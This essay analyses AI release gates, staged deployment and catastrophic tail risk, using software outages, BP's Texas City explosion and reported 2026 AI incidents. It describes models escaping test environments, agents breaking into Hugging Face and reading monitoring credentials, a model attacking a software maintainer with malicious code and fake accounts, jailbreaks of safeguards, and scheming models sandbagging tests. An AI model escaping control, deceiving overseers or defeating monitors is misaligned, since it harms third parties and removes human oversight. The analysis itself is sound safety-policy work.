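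Penalising this kind of escape during training had not prevented it either, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese news report. OpenAI considered the incident less serious than its earlier ones, but it abandoned the run and paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It lifted the pause on 1 October. OpenAI says that frontier training now has no live internet access and that a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

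### Trouble during later tests

Outside testers can also cause incidents after a developer has approved a model. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had announced in June. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no harm resulted.

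The institute had turned on internet access and turned off the model's safeguards against hacking. The public version would have those safeguards, so the test does not show what an ordinary user would have experienced. The result is still worrying because the model attacked just as often when researchers replayed the scenario and told it that its target was a real, unrelated person. Newer Claude models attacked less, but their outputs also included more frequent statements that they were being tested, which makes the improvement harder to interpret.

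Anthropic could have checked for this behaviour during its release process in June and, if it had found it, trained the model further or delayed its release. That might not have prevented the incident, because outside testers often examine models that the public cannot use. Checking the test itself would have been the more direct remedy. Before the institute connected a model without safeguards to the internet, someone could have asked whether the test needed access to real targets.

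Anthropic found similar problems when it reviewed more than 141,000 past runs of its hacking tests. 北京商报 reports that in three incidents, Claude models had reached real outside systems because networks at a testing partner were misconfigured. Two affected companies had not noticed until Anthropic told them. It is unclear from public accounts whether any of the three overlaps with the institute's incident.

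This is one of the few cases where the developer also published the number of runs. Three incidents in 141,000 runs is about one in 47,000. If incidents occurred randomly at that rate, a developer that performed 1,000 test runs before release would have about a 2% chance of seeing one, and would need 141,000 runs for a 95% chance. But the real incidents depended on faulty network settings, so they were not random, and correct settings would have removed most of the opportunity for them. An approval step that checks those settings before a test starts would take little effort and would not require predicting how the model will behave.

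Release gates depend on evidence from the same tests that cause these incidents. Stricter gates will probably require more of these tests, which could cause more incidents before release unless developers and outside testers isolate the models better.

### How many could a release gate have reached?

The cases fall into four groups. The table counts Grok's three failures separately and Amazon's four outages of March 2026 as one case.

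| How the incident arose | Cases | What might have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed and passed | GPT-4o's flattering update | A test for flattery, or a rule that experts' doubts can block a launch |
| Changed without review, as far as is known | Grok in February, May and July 2025; Amazon in December 2025 and March 2026 | Peer review that nobody can bypass, automated tests, and limits on how far an error can spread |
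| Arisen before public release | OpenAI's long-running model; the Hugging Face break-in; the September training run | Better isolation, wider monitoring and a shutdown that works |
| Arisen in later testing | The UK AI Security Institute's test | A check on the test's internet access and targets |

Approval before public release could have given reviewers a chance to catch the problem in one of the ten cases, the GPT-4o update, or in two if Anthropic could have discovered Claude Mythos 5's behaviour before approving it. Peer review of ordinary changes and approval before internal use could have added the five Grok and Amazon cases and OpenAI's long-running model, for a total of seven or eight. Review does not always stop an incident, though. OpenAI's reviewers examined both GPT-4o and the long-running model but missed or discounted the problem.

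The group of unreviewed changes is also less certain than the table suggests. xAI has not explained how it handled the July update, and most of what is known about approvals at Amazon comes from press reports that the company partly disputes.

These ten cases are not a representative sample, because each was included for having attracted attention and having a published explanation of what went wrong. OpenAI accounts for four of them, perhaps because it has published more about its failures than its competitors have. Scams and fake videos make up much of the AI Incident Database, but none are among the ten. The result of one in ten is therefore not an estimate of the share of all AI incidents that a release gate would prevent.

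## Does staged deployment catch what a single gate misses?

OpenAI's reviewers approved the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, and the company ended the problem within days because staff were watching how people reacted. Staged deployment makes this monitoring part of the plan for every release, and the developer widens access only if the results are good. This works well for faults that appear quickly and often and that the developer can undo, but it is much less effective against rare harms and deliberate misuse.

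### How a staged release works

A software team first puts the new version on a small share of its machines, often called a canary, and keeps the old version on the rest. Software compares the two groups on measures such as errors, crashes and response times. Both groups must run at the same time, because errors can rise for unrelated reasons, such as a busy evening. Before the release, the team chooses a stopping rule, for example that the new version's error rate must not exceed the old one's by more than half. If the new version breaks the rule, the software automatically restores the old one. Otherwise the team moves to a larger group and compares again.

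A small first stage exposes serious faults but misses slight ones. Suppose the old version fails on 0.5% of requests and the team compares 10,000 requests on each version. The old version should produce about 50 errors. If the new version fails twice as often, it should produce about 100, a gap that chance alone would almost never create. But if the new version fails on 0.55% of requests, it should produce about 55 errors, and a difference of five could easily be luck. To detect that increase as clearly as the doubling, the team would need about a million requests on each version.

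On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike skipped these stages and sent a faulty file to its customers' Windows machines all at once. Its program, Falcon, monitors computers for attacks, and the company regularly sends it small files describing new ones. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a version of Falcon released that February, which supplied values for only 20 of the 21 fields in a new type of file. Nobody noticed because the test files and the first several live files accepted anything in the last field, so Falcon never looked for a value there. The faulty file required a specific value in that field, and Windows crashed when Falcon tried to read the missing value.

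CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but more than eight million devices had already crashed, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Withdrawing the file did not repair those devices. It was ten days before CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of the usual number of machines were online.

The file had passed a gate, an automated validator built on the mistaken assumption that Falcon would supply all 21 values. CrowdStrike also puts each new version of Falcon through a Microsoft certification programme, but that covers only the files that exist at the time. A first stage would probably have caught the fault, because machines crashed soon after receiving the file. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of those machines, about 80,000 might have crashed instead of eight million.

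CrowdStrike now tests each new file on a canary group and then sends it to progressively wider rings of machines. After each step, it gathers data on the file's effects during a "bake-in time" and reverses the release if it finds problems. Customers can choose when and where to accept the files. The company also fixed the mismatch and made Falcon check that a value exists before reading it. Because the files protect against new attacks, customers who receive them later stay exposed for longer.

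### What a clean stage can prove

The first live files of the new type caused no trouble, although the fault was already present. A clean record is weaker evidence than it may seem, even when there is no such hidden fault.

Suppose each use of a system has the same small chance *h* of causing harm, and the uses are independent. The chance that *n* uses all pass without harm is (1 − h)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−hn) when *h* is small. The 95% upper bound is the harm rate at which so clean a record would occur only 5% of the time:

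e^(−hn) = 0.05, so hn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and h ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 sessions with no observed harm, the harm rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reports 1.2 billion weekly users. If each had one session a week, that rate would mean 360,000 harmful sessions a week. This upper limit holds only if the developer notices every harm. If it notices only half, the limit doubles to 720,000.

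The formula also helps a developer decide how quickly to widen access. If the next stage has *k* times as many uses as the last, it could contain about 3*k* harmful ones (3/n × kn). Going straight from 10,000 sessions to 1.2 billion multiplies use by 120,000, which is where the 360,000 comes from. A tenfold step risks only about 30 harmful sessions, and if the rate were really that high, the developer would almost certainly notice one and could stop. About five tenfold steps reach the same scale. This is a strong argument for several stages over one small trial, provided that it is acceptable for 30 cases of the harm to occur before the developer discovers it.

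A small deployment stage cannot show that harm is extremely rare. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one session in 1.2 billion causes harm, OpenAI would need 3.6 billion sessions without harm. If each user had one session a week, that would take three weeks of use by everyone.

### Staged releases of AI

A limited deployment can reveal what earlier tests missed, as happened when a small group of OpenAI's staff began using its long-running model. Developers and regulators have since tried quite different kinds of staged deployment.

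Since 5 October 2026, an AI from Nolla Health has been able to issue new acne prescriptions in Utah without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of skin treatments. Physician oversight loosens in stages as the number of patients grows. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact up to the 500th, and then checks a weekly sample.

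If the physician found no serious error in the first 100 cases, the true rate could still be 3%. After 500 cases without one, it could still be 0.6%, or 60 patients in every 10,000. That rate may be acceptable for acne treatments, because most mistakes would be mild and patients can stop using the product, but it would be far too high for a drug that can kill. Using the patient count to trigger looser oversight also makes sense only if a run of errors can halt the loosening. The pilot is two months old and seems to have no public results yet.

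Google also released Gemini 4 Carbon to selected users first. The independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked the model first on its index in late October, while access was still restricted (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). Google does not appear to have published what it learned from those early users, so it's hard to tell whether the restriction made the later release safer. Developers also stage releases for reasons unrelated to safety. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June, it planned to include the model in subscriptions for two weeks, then charge subscribers separately for it until it had enough capacity, because it expected demand to be very high and hard to predict.

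Anthropic considered Claude Mythos Preview too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in April that the model would go to eleven partners, including Microsoft and CrowdStrike, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The main purpose was to let these organisations repair their software before attackers had a similar model. This differs from a canary release, in which early users test the new version itself, because these organisations were mostly using the model to test other software.

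By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated high or critical in those projects and found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% deserved the rating. Maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, and some asked the company to slow down.

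In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier was suspicious of the small number of patches, objected that Anthropic was withholding details, and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) partly supports him. It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

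Anthropic said the number of patches was low because maintainers had had little time, some repair flaws without announcing it, and too few people were available to do the work. More time has not solved the problem. In November, Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reported that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. The two counts may not cover the same kinds of flaw, but early access evidently gave defenders more repairs than they had people to make. They may have little time to catch up, because Anthropic expected in June that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

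### From selected partners to the public

Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing on 2 June 2026. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) stated that, as far as Anthropic knew, no developer had safeguards strong enough for the general release of a model of this class. One week later, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a model of the same class, and said its safeguards were robust enough for the release. The company had been improving them for months, but neither announcement explains what changed during that week.

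Fable 5 relies heavily on classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests. If a request concerns hacking, biology or chemistry, a less capable model usually answers it instead. Before the release, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. They found none in over 1,000 hours, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

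Three days after the release, the US government barred foreigners from using the model. Officials had learned that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities, so it suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model the company tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests. Access resumed on 1 July.

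If Anthropic is right that the weakness was minor, users lost access to Fable 5 for nearly three weeks over a small problem. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that applying the same standard to everyone would stop essentially all new frontier releases. Anthropic is judging its own product, but it also reports that government researchers who tested the safeguards agreed they were extremely strong.

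A software team decides in advance what error rate will halt a release. Anthropic and the government had not agreed on such a rule for this release, and they had no common measure of how serious a bypass must be to halt it. Anthropic has since begun drafting a measure with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how far a bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attack still requires and how easy the technique is to discover.

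Staged access has also become less likely to lead to full release. In November 2026, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic offered that model only to vetted organisations and gave the public Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with stronger safeguards. Access to the most dangerous abilities may never extend beyond selected users.

### A fault that waited four months

Microsoft's outage of November 2026 began with an update that had already passed through every stage of deployment. The company tests changes in laboratories and on small parts of its network before deploying them widely, according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft bug undetected since July triggered worldwide outage* (2026), which draws on Microsoft's preliminary report to customers. In July, it updated the gateway servers that handle traffic for Outlook and other services, and the update ran worldwide for more than three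 months without causing problems.

It contained a fault that, under heavy load, made processes block one another until a server ran out of memory. On the evening of 11 November, traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, switched to the servers that carried Outlook traffic. An unrelated problem had already removed about 14% of their capacity. As servers failed, automated systems moved their traffic to the healthy ones, which then failed too. At the worst point, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive. Users in 74 countries and territories reported trouble within about an hour (Spiker, 2026, *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage*).

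Microsoft had tested mainly on older and weaker machines because it expected an update to break those first. This fault did more damage on newer machines with more processor cores.

Because the fault was old, the usual remedy of rolling back recent updates also failed. A security engineer at another company told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Microsoft’s outage started with a fix*, that there was "nothing to roll back". *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Charles Lamanna, the executive responsible, as saying that the company's normal tools "were unable to quickly revert the change". Engineers had to write a new update that restored the old behaviour, and Microsoft began deploying it about 15 hours after recognising the problem.

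Three months of worldwide use is a far longer record than any small stage could provide, but the 3/n bound still did not protect Microsoft because it assumes that future uses will resemble past ones. The earlier traffic had apparently never combined so much load with so little capacity. A longer trial would have helped only if that combination had occurred during it. Deliberately overloading the newest machines would have been a better test. AI developers can similarly give a model longer tasks, more tools and stranger instructions than its early users are likely to.

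### Attackers and early users

Attackers also break the bound's assumptions because they choose when to act. Someone who finds a way around a model's safeguards during a limited release has a reason to keep it secret until the model is widely available. By then there are more users to hide among, and the developer may be watching each of them less closely.

A limited release may also contain no attackers. Suppose that one public session in 1,000 is an attempted cyberattack and that one attempt in 100 gets past the safeguards. One session in 100,000 would then be harmful, which is 12,000 a week at 1.2 billion weekly sessions. A group of trusted security firms could complete ten million sessions without a single attempted attack. The formula would give a harm rate below 1 in 3 million, but that rate would apply only to those firms.

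Developers therefore face a trade-off when they choose early users. Trusted users do less harm during the first stage, but their behaviour is a poor guide to what the public will do. A software team can largely avoid this trade-off by choosing its canary machines at random. But if a model might help with serious attacks, choosing users at random would give some attackers access from the start. Anthropic's payments to outsiders who look for jailbreaks are a partial substitute for random selection, because they bring in people who really try to break the safeguards. But a criminal who expects to earn more from an attack than from a reward has little reason to take part.

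Honest feedback from early users can still mislead a developer if those users share a bias. Adding more users like them reduces random error but does not correct the bias. For example, the people who tried GPT-4o's update before its launch liked it, and a larger group of similar people might have liked it too.

### Weights that nobody can recall

A developer can often limit the damage from these failures by withdrawing the release. Anthropic received the government's letter about Fable 5 at 5:21 p.m. and suspended the model that day, although it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. It could do this because the model ran on computers that Anthropic or its partners controlled.

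A developer that has published a model's weights has no such option, and a safer version released later does not replace the copies that people already hold. Anyone with the weights could also run the model without safeguards such as Fable 5's classifiers, which are separate systems. The developer could not monitor requests for signs of misuse either.

Before publishing the weights, the developer can still offer the model through its own service for a long period, first to a small group and then to the public. Publishing the weights releases them to everyone at once, as CrowdStrike did with its file. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but the developer can't withdraw the weights, so publishing them needs its own release gate. The tests at that gate should cover the model without its outer safeguards, because some people will run it that way.

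### Combining gates and stages

A gate and a staged release can each reduce harm, but the benefit of using both depends on whether they catch the same faults. In the earlier example, 4% of the proposals the board reviewed were faulty, and it stopped half of those. Each fault that got through caused a loss of £100,000. Suppose the team also releases in stages, and the first stage exposes 80% of all faults after they have done 1% of their full harm. The other 20% do their full harm.

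| Checks | Expected harm per proposal |
|---|---|
| None | £4,000 |
| Board only | £2,000 |
| Stages only | £832 |
| Both, if the board stops only faults that the first stage would expose | £812 |
| Both, if the two catch faults independently | £416 |
| Both, if the board stops every fault that the first stage would miss | £20 |

When the team releases in stages, the same board, with the same detection rate, saves between £20 and £812 per proposal. Its false alarms cost £768 per proposal in the earlier example, not counting delays. For routine software, a good staged release can therefore remove most of the reason to have a board. The board is still worth having if it concentrates on faults that an early stage would miss, or if the possible harm is much greater than £100,000.

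Reviewers who approve an AI model could divide the work in the same way. Early users will quickly expose clumsy answers and frequent crashes, so reviewers can spend their time on rare conditions, determined attackers and steps that nobody can undo. They can also approve a plan for the stages instead of the whole release. The plan would set who gets access first, how long each stage lasts, what result would stop it and who can withdraw the model. Each decision to widen access would then be smaller and could draw on evidence from the previous stage.

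The calculation depends heavily on the 1% figure, the share of harm that occurs before the developer stops the release. For a crash or a bad prescription, a small first stage keeps that share low. If a single user could cause an irreversible catastrophe, the share could be 100% even in the smallest stage, and only a check before anyone had access could prevent the catastrophe.

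## Do catastrophic risks overturn the lesson from ordinary outages?

DORA's surveys covered failures that software teams could repair, mostly within hours or days. Someone can accept their results and still argue that they are irrelevant to tail risk, the risk of a very rare event whose harm is far larger than that of ordinary failures. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The change failure rate counts failures and ignores how much harm each one does.
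2. Fast repair is no remedy for harm that nobody can undo.
3. Catastrophes are too rare for developers to learn from them by trial and error.
4. Developers should therefore put more weight on prevention before release than a software team does.

The premises are largely true, so surveys of outages cannot show that a gate for frontier models is useless. But the conclusion supports a release gate only if the gate comes before the harm and stops a reasonable share of dangerous models.

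### Counting failures and counting harm

Suppose one AI release in ten causes an ordinary failure costing $5 million, and one in 10,000 causes a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. Ordinary failures would then cost an average of $500,000 per release and catastrophes $100 million, although only about one failure in 1,000 would be a catastrophe. These figures, like the other costs and risks below, are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones.

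An approval gate that stopped a fifth of the catastrophes but doubled the ordinary failures by making releases larger would prevent $20 million of expected harm per release and add $500,000 from ordinary failures. A survey of failed releases would show only that the failure rate had risen from 10% to 20%.

Incident counts can be a poor measure of harm in ordinary IT too. At the firms the FCA studied, changes caused a much larger share of severe incidents than of customer-facing incidents overall. DORA's restore time captures part of the difference in severity, but it would be the same for six hours without a checkout page and six hours of a spreading cyberattack.

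The result of this example depends heavily on the chance of catastrophe. If that chance were one in 100 million per release, the gate would prevent only $2,000 of expected harm and still add $500,000. The first premise is true, but it matters only if catastrophes are likely enough to account for much of the total harm.

### Harm that nobody can undo

A software team can tolerate a fairly high failure rate if it restores service quickly. That approach fails when a fault kills someone, or when other people already hold copies of a dangerous model's weights.

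Many failures take time to grow, however, and a developer that notices early can limit them. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) summarises the company's technical report on the July break-in at Hugging Face. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity by agents, and the staff on call decided that the test could continue. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. Stopping the test in June might have prevented the break-in without any approval step.

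A fast reaction helps only while the developer still controls whatever is doing the harm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worried in September that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents that behaved as badly as the ones that attacked Hugging Face, but was more capable, could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Switching off the model on the developer's own computers would presumably not stop a botnet that had spread to millions of others. Amodei gives no probability for this scenario and bases it on one incident and the recent speed of AI progress.

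### A century of releases

Suppose frontier developers together release 30 models a year and each release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. It would take about 3,000 releases (3 ÷ 0.001, from the 3/n bound), or about a century, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one catastrophe. Ten years without one would be weak evidence of safety, because there is about a 74% chance that 300 releases at this level of risk would all be safe.

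Comparing approval processes would take far longer, about 3,000 years if half of the releases went through a gate that halved their risk. Researchers would need that long to see about 68 catastrophes, 45 without the gate and 23 with it, which would give them an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

Models are becoming more capable, so the risk would not stay constant for a century anyway, and a clean record from weak models is poor evidence about strong ones. Critics therefore cannot use incident counts to show that gates are useless against tail risk, nor can a developer cite years without a disaster as proof that its gate works.

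### When a gate is worth its delay

Developers and governments must instead decide by estimating. For catastrophes, the earlier rule for when a gate is worth having simplifies to

p × s × L > D

where *p* is the chance that a release would cause a catastrophe, *s* is the gate's detection rate, *L* is the loss and *D* is the average cost of delay per release, including delays to models that were safe all along.

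Suppose the delay costs $50 million, the gate stops 20% of catastrophic releases and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The gate is worth its cost if *p* exceeds $50 million / (0.2 × $1 trillion), which is 1 in 4,000 per release. If the gate stops only 2% of catastrophic releases, *p* must exceed 1 in 400. The table gives the thresholds for smaller losses.

| Loss from a catastrophe | Gate stops 20% | Gate stops 2% |
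|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1 in 4 | Never pays |
| $300 billion | 1 in 1,200 | 1 in 120 |
| $1 trillion | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 400 |

The smallest loss is SB 53's threshold for property damage, and the middle one is in the range that Amodei fears. If each life counts as $10 million, a disaster that killed 100,000 people would cost $1 trillion. A gate with these costs is a poor way to prevent billion-dollar accidents unless such accidents are very likely, so the case for the gate depends heavily on which catastrophes people have in mind.

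The gate's detection rate matters just as much. If a release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion loss, a gate that catches 20% of catastrophic releases prevents $200 million of expected loss, at a delay cost of $50 million. At a 2% detection rate, it prevents only $20 million and isn't worth the delay. The cost of delay could also be much higher. At $1 billion per release, the two risk thresholds for the largest loss would rise to 1 in 200 and 1 in 20.

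Estimates of *s* can easily be too high. They should count only the catastrophes that the gate averts for good, because stopping a dangerous model achieves little if the developer releases it unchanged a month later. The rule also compares the gate only with doing nothing. If the developer could avert 30% of catastrophes by spending the same $50 million on isolating and monitoring its models, that would be a better use of the money than a gate that averts 20%.

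### Injury rates at Texas City

Because catastrophes are too rare to count, a company might count small failures instead and assume that fewer small failures mean fewer disasters. BP relied on a version of this assumption before an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured more than 170 on 23 March 2005.

The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), led by former US secretary of state James Baker, examined BP's five American refineries. It distinguished personal safety from process safety. Personal safety concerns accidents such as falls and vehicle collisions, which usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety concerns leaks, corrosion, excessive pressure and other faults that can lead to explosions.

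BP had significantly improved its injury rates and took this as a sign that its process safety was acceptable too. The panel concluded that this had created a "false sense of confidence". Many precautions affect only one kind of accident. For example, a handrail prevents falls but does not stop a pipe from corroding. BP also tracked some measures relevant to explosions but apparently did not understand or accept what they indicated.

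The panel's instructions excluded finding the cause of the explosion, so its report does not show that better measures would have prevented it. But the panel found similar weaknesses at all five refineries, including apparent complacency about serious risks, so the problem went beyond one badly run site.

At an AI company, outages and clumsy answers resemble the falls. Models that get around restrictions, alarms that nobody acts on and shutdowns that fail resemble the leaks and corroded pipes. A developer could halve its outages through smaller releases and better automated tests without making its models any less useful to someone building a biological weapon. Using DORA's change failure rate to judge the risk of catastrophe would repeat BP's mistake.

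This doesn't mean BP needed more approvals. The panel was concerned that BP's safety audits focused on compliance and on whether the required management systems were in place. A release gate could fail in the same way if its reviewers check that every report exists but not whether its evidence is good. The panel also found that BP's head office had imposed so many well-meant initiatives that it overloaded refinery staff, which may have made the refineries less safe.

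### Learning from near misses

BP counted the wrong small failures, but it could have learned from others. The panel found that BP could have identified many of its weaknesses from earlier process accidents, including some at its site in Grangemouth, Scotland, in 2000. But BP's systems probably led to under-reporting of near misses, and its investigations lacked an effective way to find underlying causes. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the explosion, called on BP's executives to improve incident reporting and use new indicators of safety.

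The Hugging Face break-in is the best-known warning of this kind in AI. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, notes that the immediate consequences were limited but could have been much worse in a hospital or a power grid. Sabin reports that Anthropic and Meta have both said their models also hacked real systems during tests before release. Amodei argues that every frontier developer should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it.

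Investigators learn most from a near miss when they keep looking after finding the immediate fault. OpenAI at first saw the break-in mainly as a security problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company later traced it to models that resorted to unintended strategies when tasks were hard. According to Sabin, OpenAI also found that it had sometimes rewarded models in training after they exploited flaws in their environment, which can reinforce the habit. Changing what training rewards could make models less likely to look for another route after OpenAI repairs one security flaw.

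Near misses also help people estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. Suppose a catastrophe requires an agent to escape its test environment, the monitors to miss it and the shutdown to fail. If the chances are 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10 and 1 in 10, and the failures are independent, all three will occur together in 1 in 100,000 runs. A developer needs far fewer runs to estimate each chance than to see all three failures at once.

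But the failures may not be independent. Sabin reports that OpenAI's agents also broke into the company's own systems in July and read stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. An agent that is good at escaping may also be good at interfering with alarms. If every escape also defeated the monitors and the shutdown, the chance of catastrophe would be 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the first estimate.

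The third premise is therefore too strong. Although developers cannot learn from a series of catastrophes, they can learn from smaller failures with the same causes if staff report them and someone has the authority to stop work. An approval step could help by requiring the developer to explain its recent near misses before a model goes further. OpenAI's staff had noticed warning signs weeks before the break-in, so they mainly needed a rule for when to act on them.

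### Dangers that reviewers may miss

The most dangerous models may also be the hardest to recognise. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, discusses scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. A scheming model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities to avoid extra restrictions. An approval gate could therefore detect a respectable share of dangerous models overall but very few of the most dangerous ones.

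Westover (2026) takes this objection further in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*. He writes for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress and wants to slow it down. He criticises a proposal that would require a developer to convince outside auditors that a model will not cause harm or escape human control, and to halt development until it had dealt with their concerns. He argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so auditors would have to rely on disputed judgements under heavy pressure to let work continue. He expects that they would approve dangerous models, and that companies would carry on as before "with a stamp of approval".

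An approval gate that stops few catastrophic releases could be worse than no gate. Suppose it stops 2% of them, but developers trust it and relax other precautions, which raises the chance of a catastrophe by 5%. The overall risk would then be about 3% higher than without the gate (1.05 × 0.98 ≈ 1.03).

If developers had to prove their models safe, reviewers could reject an unconvincing argument without finding the danger themselves. This would catch many more dangerous models, but if Westover is right that no convincing argument exists yet, it would also stop every safe model of similar ability. Supporters of this requirement would therefore have to defend it as a ban on highly capable models, with a cost far above $50 million.

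Westover prefers limits that do not depend on what reviewers find, such as barring developers from using any model less than six months old for AI research. Such limits delay safe models as well as dangerous ones. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, his colleague Lifland (2026) still thinks governments should have the power to block releases, training and internal use. Lifland expects many problems with government decisions but prefers them to trusting companies to weigh the public's interests against their own.

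### Rivals and defenders

Delay can carry a tail risk of its own. If a careful developer waits, a less careful one may build a dangerous model first. Let *r* be the chance that the delay causes an equally large catastrophe in this way. The gate then pays if

p × s × L > D + r × L

If a gate has a 20% chance of detecting a 1 in 1,000 risk of a $1 trillion loss, it prevents $200 million of expected loss. If the delay costs $50 million, the gate is no longer worth having once *r* exceeds about 1 in 6,700. Someone who justifies a gate by assuming an enormous loss must therefore take even a small effect on rivals seriously, because the same loss is used to calculate both the gate's benefit and the harm from that effect.

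In his November essay, Amodei argues that developers should slow down but rejects a complete pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays Amodei's answer to the worry about China, which is that America has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China. Mowshowitz, who often criticises Anthropic, agrees but doubts that the precautions Amodei has in mind would be enough.

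Slowing American developers may also slow Chinese ones. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to pace the US frontier* that Chinese companies would have less advanced work to steal and weaker American models to distil, which means training their own models on those models' output. A gate on public release mainly affects distillation. It does little to prevent theft, because a thief can take a model, or the methods for making one, before release.

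Amodei proposes that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Lifland used a forecasting model to estimate that applying this wait to every improvement from January 2027 would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These are medians of very uncertain forecasts. Westover puts the American lead over China at several months, so the wait could use up much of that lead by the time nearly all white-collar work is automated, unless China slowed down too.

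The same model suggests that the length of a delay is a poor measure of its benefit. Anthropic's decision to start its next large training run at least six weeks late postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days in the model, because other research continues.

Defenders may also need the model that an approval gate holds back. Amodei expects AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. Restricted release, as in Project Glasswing, reduces this problem by giving selected defenders access first. Hospitals and small companies that aren't selected benefit only where the selected organisations repair software they use.

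### Bigger jumps and lost evidence

If a developer continues its research while a model waits for approval, its next release will be a bigger jump in capability, and the public will have less time to find weaknesses and adapt at each level. The developer can avoid this by also holding back training, as OpenAI did when it delayed Astra, but that costs more and is harder for outsiders to check.

Westover adds that a rule against dangerous deployments discourages developers from releasing models at all, and from running tests in which the models might misbehave. Outsiders would then know less about what the best models can do and might feel safer than they are.

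Stix and colleagues note that gradual release, by contrast, lets developers learn from how people use a model and adjust its safeguards. Users also try things that testers do not think of, and outside researchers can study the model once they have access to it.

Amodei argues that slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying their risks to learning about human psychology from bacteria, but calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If he is right, a delay is much more useful once developers have models that show the dangerous behaviour in a mild form. But developers can study such models in isolation, so his argument supports building and testing them more than releasing them.

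Whether the evidence from a release is worth the risk depends on how dangerous the released model is. Suppose developers learn enough from one release to raise their detection rate for the next from 2% to 20%. If the next model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, this knowledge is worth an expected $180 million. Releasing a model with a 1 in 100,000 chance of the same catastrophe has an expected cost of $10 million, far less than the knowledge is worth. If the released model's chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected cost is $1 billion, and developers would have to apply what they learned to at least six later models to make up for it.

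The case for gradual release is therefore strong while models are fairly safe and weakens as they become more dangerous. It is hard to tell when models have become dangerous enough to weaken that case, because developers usually discover a new ability by testing or using the model that has it.

### Harm before any public release

Even a perfect approval process for public release would miss harm that happens before release. Stix and colleagues expect the most advanced systems to spend longer and longer in internal deployment. OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. A developer whose models can do AI research may gain more by using them privately than by selling access, because its competitors then cannot learn from them.

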